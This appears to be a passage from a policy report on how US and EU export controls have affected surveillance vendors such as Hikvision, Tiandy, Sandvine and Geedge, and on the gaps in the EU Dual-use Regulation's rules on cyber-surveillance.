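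In March 2025, a UN fact-finding mission described newer surveillance tools in Iran. An app called Nazer let police and approved members of the public report a vehicle's license plate, location and time, which triggered a message to the owner. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in taxis, ambulances and public transport. The mission also reported drones used to look for women without headscarves, and face recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran.

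Rights groups also accused Iranian authorities of using camera footage to trace people after the nationwide protests of the winter of 2025–26. But security agencies can use phone records, informants and pictures from social media as well. Without the case files, it's hard to know how often the first lead came from a camera.

It is even harder to tell whose cameras they used. Tiandy's sales to Iranian police make it a plausible supplier, but no public document ties its equipment to a particular headscarf fine or arrest. Iran also had other suppliers, including the German company Bosch, which has acknowledged selling thousands of cameras there between 2016 and 2018. An inventory of the cameras feeding the police control rooms would show which companies supplied them. In any case, Tiandy's listing did not stop headscarf enforcement from becoming more sophisticated.

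### Sandvine and Egypt

Sandvine makes deep packet inspection equipment, which telecoms companies use for ordinary tasks such as managing congestion. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used a Sandvine device on an Egyptian network to try to infect opposition politician Ahmed Eltantawy's phone with spyware. When he opened certain unencrypted websites, the device redirected his phone to a malicious page.

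The United States listed Sandvine five months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) states that Egypt used the company's technology to monitor the web on a large scale, block news, and target political actors and human rights activists. The document cites no other country's use of the equipment.

On 21 October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove Sandvine from the Entity List. According to the bureau's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), Sandvine had replaced its leadership, added human rights experts and set up an ethics committee to vet business decisions. It had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24. It also promised to spend some of its profits on protecting rights and to watch for misuse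 in the countries where it stayed. Sandvine (2024) called this a "democracy-only" realignment.

Sandvine's case is the best evidence that a listing can change a vendor's conduct. The company also faced other pressures, including Citizen Lab's research and years of campaigning, but it is hard to believe Sandvine would have given up so many markets within eight months without the listing. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but warned that the promises might not last and that other companies might now expect to be removed from the list early. The departments of Commerce and State said they would monitor Sandvine. Publishing the names of the 56 countries, with the date support ended in each, would let others check too.

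### Who left Pakistan, and when

Global Voices and Amnesty International's investigation both date Sandvine's departure from Pakistan to 2023, before the United States listed the company. The departure is therefore unclear evidence that the listing worked, although the Global Voices article attributes it to "the political pressure of US sanctions".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Geedge records a project win in an unnamed "South Asian country", possibly Pakistan |
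| 2023 | Sandvine leaves Pakistan and Geedge begins work there |
| 27 February 2024 | The United States lists Sandvine over Egypt |
| 21 October 2024 | The bureau announces the company's removal |
| 23 October 2024 | The removal takes effect |

The last date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). The listing therefore can't have caused the exit, and the reasons given for the listing don't include Pakistan. Sandvine might have left because it feared American action, but establishing that would require a letter or board minutes from 2023. If the unnamed South Asian country was Pakistan, its government may have been preparing to replace Sandvine anyway.

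The bureau did not say which 32 countries Sandvine had left, or when. If Pakistan is one of them, the total includes at least one departure that the listing did not cause.

A vendor's departure may change little for the people under surveillance, as Geedge's takeover from Sandvine in Pakistan shows. Installing equipment at every telecoms company and connecting it to the traffic is the expensive part of building a national filter. Sandvine stopped supporting its system when it left, but the machines and connections remained, and Geedge developed its own system on that hardware. Pakistan therefore got a more capable filter without having to start again. Global Voices cites a count of 21 internet shutdowns in the country in 2024, although officials can order a shutdown without Geedge's help.

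A departing vendor could make this harder by removing its equipment, erasing the software or disabling the machines. The bureau's announced reforms don't include any of these steps. Pakistan might have refused to let Sandvine's staff into the data centres, but future sales contracts could at least give vendors the right to disable a system remotely after serious abuse. However, a vendor that can switch off a country's equipment may also be able to spy through it.

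### What the three listings achieved

| | Weakened the vendor | Changed its conduct | Prevented misuse by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Slightly, through higher costs and perhaps slower growth | Slightly, with a late and partial retreat from Xinjiang | No sign of it |
| Tiandy | Unclear; it lost Intel as a supplier | No sign of it | No; Iran expanded its enforcement |
| Sandvine | Yes; it gave up business in many countries | Yes, if the promises last | Not in Pakistan; unknown in Egypt |

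Sandvine probably agreed to reform because it needed the United States much more than the Chinese companies do. It was based in North America and wanted to keep its customers in democracies, so access to American technology was worth more to it than its business in the 56 countries it gave up. Hikvision earns about two-thirds of its revenue in China, where its police customers and state owners would object if it left the surveillance business. The United States could offer to remove Hikvision from the Entity List in return for reform, but the reforms would have to cover its business in China.

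The trade controls on Sandvine would look more effective if Egypt turned out to have stopped blocking websites. Researchers could test whether sites that Egypt blocked in 2023 now open, and look for the network signatures of a new vendor's equipment. If the sites are still blocked and the signatures have changed, Egypt has probably replaced Sandvine with another vendor, as Pakistan did with Geedge.

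The United States can also put the buyer on its Entity List. The Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) names Myanmar's Ministry of Transport and Communications and two companies for providing surveillance equipment and services to the military regime. The listings came in March 2023, the same month as Geedge's draft contract with the junta. Fourteen months later, users across Myanmar found their VPNs blocked. Listing a ministry can cut it off from American equipment but can't stop a Chinese company from delivering a complete system.

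### The proposals of July 2024

The Entity List restricts exports to individually named companies, which are usually added after the harm has happened. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed broader rules that would have made exporters check the product and the buyer before a sale.

The first proposal would have controlled facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance or scanning crowds, as a new category of product. It left out systems that let a person unlock a phone, car or building. Unlike a catch-all control, which can apply to any product when the use is risky, it would have covered only products that fitted the description. A company that sold a general-purpose recogniser might have argued that its product was not designed for scanning crowds.

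The second proposal concerned "foreign security end users", meaning police, prison services and other bodies with powers to arrest, detain or monitor people. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them any item on the American control list. This requirement would have applied mainly in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Myanmar, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Egypt and Pakistan were not among them, so the rule would have done little to restrict sales to their police.

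Even a strict version of the rule would have affected only part of the trade. American exporters made only about 13% of the surveillance AI deals that Beraja and colleagues recorded. The rule would also have covered some foreign systems with American parts, but Chinese vendors have been replacing those parts since 2019. Its main benefit would have been to keep American companies out of abusive projects, which is worthwhile even if the buyer finds another supplier.

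The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalising either proposal, and no final version appears to have followed. In September 2025 the Trump administration tried to close a different gap by extending Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Within about six weeks it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. To know whether they may supply a vendor's subsidiary, companies therefore have to follow trade negotiations as well as human rights findings.

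### Renting chips across a border

Chinese companies have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them. A data centre in another country buys the chips, and the Chinese company rents time on them over the internet, so only the data and the finished model cross the border.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to limit this. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on who uses the chips, whether or not they are training a model to track people.

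Losing access to overseas data centres could slow the companies that train the largest models. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all such access. Geedge's researchers had already complained of a chip shortage in 2024, but the small models that many surveillance products need can run on weaker hardware.

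The rule has much less effect on a model that already exists. Hikvision can put a compact version into a recorder with a modest chip and sell it to any police force. If the new rule holds back surveillance vendors, the first sign should be longer gaps between their new models, except at vendors that train on Chinese chips at home.

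## European controls on cyber-surveillance exports

The main European law, the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), restricts exports based on what a product does and how the buyer intends to use it, whereas the US Entity List restricts companies by name. The regulation covers some internet monitoring systems, but European companies can usually export street cameras with face recognition without a licence, because it defines surveillance equipment as equipment designed for covert monitoring.

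The rules are public, so what they cover is well documented. There is much less evidence about which products went to which governments, and hardly any about whether the rules have affected later AI models.

### Covert surveillance by design

The regulation requires a licence to export any product on its control list, Annex I, which has more than 1,800 entries. It also defines a category of "cyber-surveillance items", only some of which are on the list. These are products that their makers specially designed for watching people covertly, using data that the products intercept, copy or examine on computer or telecoms systems.

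Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if people can't objectively expect it. Monitoring in a public place can count as covert, for example if the operator uses the data for a purpose it has not disclosed.

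Wernick (2023) points out in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* that the focus on secrecy leaves out the deterrent effect of surveillance that people know about. A government that wants to discourage protest may prefer visible cameras.

The term "dual-use" could narrow the law further. The regulation defines dual-use products as having both civilian and military uses, and a tool built only for police might have no military use. In September 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, recommended a broad reading that takes human rights violations into account, according to Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens*. Her opinion, which doesn't bind the court, concerned an Austrian company's plan to export two-seater aircraft to Myanmar.

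### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The EU takes the surveillance products on its list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree on which weapons and dual-use products to control. In 2013 the group added systems for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale and "intrusion software", which gives an operator secret access to phones and computers. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) traces these additions to revelations that North African security forces had used European surveillance products, and to a campaign by privacy and human rights groups. Controls on equipment that intercepts phone traffic began in 2012, after the Libyan regime had used such equipment.

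Wassenaar decisions aren't legally binding, and each government decides how to apply them. China is not a member, so its companies follow only Chinese rules when they export from China. Russia is a member and can block additions, because the group works by consensus. In 2024, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought political divisions made the group unlikely to soon control services that trick phone networks into revealing users' locations.

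A stalemate at Wassenaar also slows the EU, because the Commission can add products to Annex I only in line with commitments that governments have made in groups like Wassenaar or in treaties. The Commission had proposed a separate EU list of surveillance products, but the final regulation doesn't include one, according to *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. For anything Wassenaar hasn't listed, the regulation relies mainly on a catch-all control.

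### What an exporter has to know

Article 5 contains the catch-all control, which covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for such items. If an exporter learns through its own checks that a buyer intends one of these uses, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

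Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" of misuse only if it has positive knowledge of what the buyer intends. Suppose a company offers a phone-tracking system to a ministry that jailed journalists last year. That record is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove what the ministry plans to do with this system. If the tender names opposition politicians to track, the company is aware and must notify the authority, but a ministry could avoid this by leaving the names out.

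This standard gives companies a reason not to look too closely. The guidelines try to counter that by requiring exporters to actively assess the risk. They list red flags, such as marketing that promotes covert use or reports that governments have misused a similar product. Human Rights Watch also quotes a leaflet in which the German export authority warns that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness.

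Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how strict the duty to screen exports is. Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, advise companies that they must check each transaction in detail. Human Rights Watch objects that the EU guidelines recommend checks without requiring them. Both are partly right, because the guidelines treat screening as compulsory but only "encourage" exporters to follow the specific steps.

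Member states can go further by requiring a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. Under Article 9, they can also control unlisted dual-use products for human rights reasons, whether or not the surveillance is covert. Germany and Spain have put systems that store intercepted data on their national lists, according to SIPRI. A country could list face recognition for scanning crowds in the same way, and Article 10 would let authorities elsewhere in the EU require licences based on that listing. This is probably the quickest way to cover street surveillance, since it requires neither agreement within the Wassenaar Arrangement nor a new definition.

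### Licences granted and refused

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), companies made 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for telecoms interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. National authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023.

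Authorities refused exports in only about 4% of their decisions in 2024. Companies may not bother to apply when they expect a refusal, and some of the buyers may have been democracies with good safeguards, so the low rate doesn't prove the authorities were lax. Outsiders can't judge the decisions without knowing which products went to which countries, and the Commission publishes products and destinations separately.

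Human Rights Watch argues that this defeats the purpose of the regulation's transparency rules. The Commission replied that so few companies export these products that more detailed figures could reveal who they are. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives the Commission some support, mentioning commercial confidentiality and the danger that foreign suppliers could undercut a refusal to authorise an export. But statistical offices often avoid identifying companies by blanking out individual cells in a table, and the Commission could do the same.

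Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the missing details. Many replies were incomplete, but the group identified exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. This is good evidence that EU countries allow sales to governments with poor human rights records, but it doesn't show what the buyers did with the products. Human Rights Watch writes only that such exports have "likely" contributed to abuses. *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* (Halim, 2026) similarly concludes that weak EU controls leave the trade largely unchecked.

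The catch-all control seems to have had little effect so far. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that use of the control had been limited, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for concrete examples of products that might need a licence, but the final guidelines contain no case studies.

### Four products under the rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to four products if a company exported them from the EU.

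| Product | On the control list? | Designed for covert surveillance? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street camera with face recognition | No | Camera: no. Software or whole system: perhaps | Usually not |
| Internet inspection gateway | Yes, if it can search for individuals and map their relationships | Arguable for simpler versions | Yes if listed; otherwise only if an authority requires it |
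| Thales licence-management software | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Openly downloadable vision model | No | Usually not | Usually not |

The guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public, because these cameras don't collect data from a computer or telecoms system. Face-recognition software that analyses stored video could count as a cyber-surveillance item, as could a complete system of cameras and AI, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. SIPRI doubts that software using images from visible cameras could meet this test. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the products that the catch-all might cover. The guidelines discuss it under a heading about potential items, but only to explain that it is excluded.

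Uganda's cameras illustrate the difficulty. Police promoted them as a way to cut violent crime, then used them to look for suspects after the protests of November 2020. Under the guidelines, using footage for an undisclosed purpose might make the surveillance covert. But the definition depends on the main purpose the makers designed the system for, which later misuse doesn't change. A European vendor in Huawei's position could say it had sold an ordinary crime-fighting tool.

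One entry on the list covers equipment for national-scale networks that extracts and indexes data about internet traffic, searches it using personal identifiers and maps people's relationships. A European version of Geedge's full internet gateway package, including the relationship maps it tested in Xinjiang, would probably match this entry. The exporter would then need a licence regardless of what it knew about the buyer.

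A gateway that only sorts and blocks traffic might not match the entry. Article 5 could still apply, since the preamble gives deep packet inspection as an example of a risky technology. But the preamble also treats products for network security and service quality as generally harmless, and a company like Sandvine could say its equipment serves those purposes. A vendor could also argue that its product is mainly for censorship, not surveillance. The Council of the European Union excludes phone jammers from the definition because they collect no data. The argument for excluding a gateway would be weaker, because it has to examine traffic to block it.

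Sanctions can be stricter than the ordinary rules. The guidelines cite EU sanctions on Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela that restricted exports of certain surveillance equipment. A sale to a vendor in China could avoid such a restriction if the exporter didn't know where the finished system would go.

Global Voices, citing InterSecLab's analysis of the leak, reports that Geedge used Sentinel HASP, a product from a Thales subsidiary, to limit how long clients could use Geedge's software and so charge them for it. Managing licences isn't surveillance, so Sentinel falls outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items. Annex I controls many encryption products but exempts encryption that only manages digital rights. That exemption probably covers Sentinel.

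The guidelines encourage exporters to consider whether a product could become part of an abusive system. SIPRI takes this to mean that Article 5 could cover components specially designed for covert surveillance. On this reading, Article 5 does not cover general-purpose components, even when the exporter knows that a surveillance company is buying them.

Thales replied that Geedge's software "does not rely on Sentinel to function" and that Sentinel had nothing to do with surveillance. Sentinel did help Geedge get paid for a surveillance product, although it doesn't inspect traffic and Geedge could presumably have used another licensing tool. A law covering every such component would also have to cover databases and operating systems, which would be unworkable. It would be much simpler for Thales to refuse to supply Geedge.

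Publishing a model can legally be an export, because the regulation covers making software available electronically to people outside the EU. A company in Paris that posts a vision model's weights on a public website could therefore come under the law. But a general vision model is not on the control list, and its developers did not design it mainly for covert surveillance. Notes in Annex I also exempt listed software that is in the public domain, meaning anyone may pass it on without restriction. The catch-all for unlisted items is also hard to apply, since the publisher rarely knows who will download the model or why.

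Revoking a licence does not delete the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Someone could retrain the model to search intercepted photographs and run it on their own computers. If they sold the result from the EU, the law might apply again, because the new product could count as specially designed for covert surveillance. It would not apply to a police force in Kampala that retrained the model itself. Any effective control would therefore have to come before publication, when nobody knows who the users will be.

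The United States also exempted models with published weights from its broader AI export rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

### Banned at home, sold abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or use in the EU. A company that may not sell a social scoring system to a French city can therefore develop one in France for a ministry outside the EU. Amnesty International criticised this as a double standard when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

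The dual-use rules do little to fill this gap because their surveillance controls apply only to covert surveillance. They don't cover systems that a ministry uses openly to score citizens from its own benefit records, or live face recognition on visible cameras.

The EU could forbid the export of anything the AI Act bans. This would work well for a product with no legal use, such as a face database built by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. It would be harder to apply to live face recognition, which European police may use for some purposes with a court's approval. The same software can be used legally or illegally, and a licensing officer in Berlin can't monitor how operators in Lahore use it. A licence with conditions would be more practical than a ban for this kind of software.

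Stricter controls would also take up exporters' time and reduce their sales. SIPRI says governments have avoided controlling tools with real civilian uses for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The European Union promised in the regulation's preamble not to harm exporters' global competitiveness. So far, the licensing burden looks small, with 320 applications in 2024 compared with more than 133,000 authorisations and notifications for other dual-use trade. But companies also have to check sales that never lead to an application, and adding face recognition to the list could greatly increase the number of applications.

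Foreign buyers could turn to Chinese vendors, as they could under the American controls, but a European rule would at least keep European companies from contributing to the abuse.

Enforcement is difficult even under the present rules. According to the European Commission, EU countries had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering all dual-use controls in 2024. They carried out 1,353 compliance audits and reported 270 infringements. Customs officers can stop equipment at a port but cannot stop software that a customer downloads.

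### The review of 2026

The Commission is evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation. The review will consider human rights, burdens on trade and the competitiveness of European industry (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*). A targeted consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and a public one ran until mid-October (PwC, *EU Commission*, 2026). The law gives the Commission until September 2028 to complete the evaluation.

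Recent changes have mostly concerned other technologies. In 2025 the Commission issued a recommendation on coordinating national control lists, which could help if a member state decided to list face recognition. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September 2026 update to Annex I added products in areas such as chipmaking, advanced computing and 3D printing. Such updates can change the list but not the definition of cyber-surveillance, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the regulation itself to remove the word "covert".

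### Voluntary codes and conditions after the sale

The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in 2021, and some 25 governments had endorsed its code of conduct when the code came out in 2023. They promised to consider human rights when licensing dual-use products that buyers could misuse for serious abuses, and to share information about the risks. The code covers more than covert surveillance, so governments could apply it to street cameras. But it is voluntary and doesn't oblige anyone to refuse a sale, and China has not endorsed it.

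The Pall Mall Process, an initiative led by Britain and France, has a separate code on commercial hacking tools. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, Brockmann (2026) advises the code's supporters on using export controls against the spread and misuse of these tools.

Another idea is to refuse patents for surveillance inventions, which Wernick rejects in most cases. European patent law doesn't exclude an invention merely because someone could misuse it, and published patents help outsiders learn how surveillance systems work.

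Lenders could have more influence, because they can attach conditions to each payment. Barclays Bank of Ghana, for example, helped pay for Ghana's camera network. A bank in that position could release the money in stages, after an outside auditor had checked who was searching the system and why. This would do little where a Chinese state bank provides most of the finance, as one did in Ghana, unless that bank set similar conditions.

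Buyers need maintenance and updates for years, which gives a vendor influence long after the sale. European law makes only partial use of this. Sending an update abroad is an export of software, so it may need a licence. Repairs, training and advice come under Article 8, which covers assistance for weapons programmes and certain military uses but not for repression. A European engineer could therefore train police to use an interception system against dissidents without a licence under that article. Adding repression to Article 8 would close this gap for European companies.

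A vendor can also sell software that expires, as Geedge did with Sentinel. A contract could make each annual renewal depend on an independent review of the search logs. If the buyer refused the review, the vendor would withhold new features but keep fixing security flaws, because criminals might otherwise steal the data of people already under surveillance. Few vendors would choose to risk losing a customer this way, so licensing authorities would probably have to make such a contract a condition of the original export licence.
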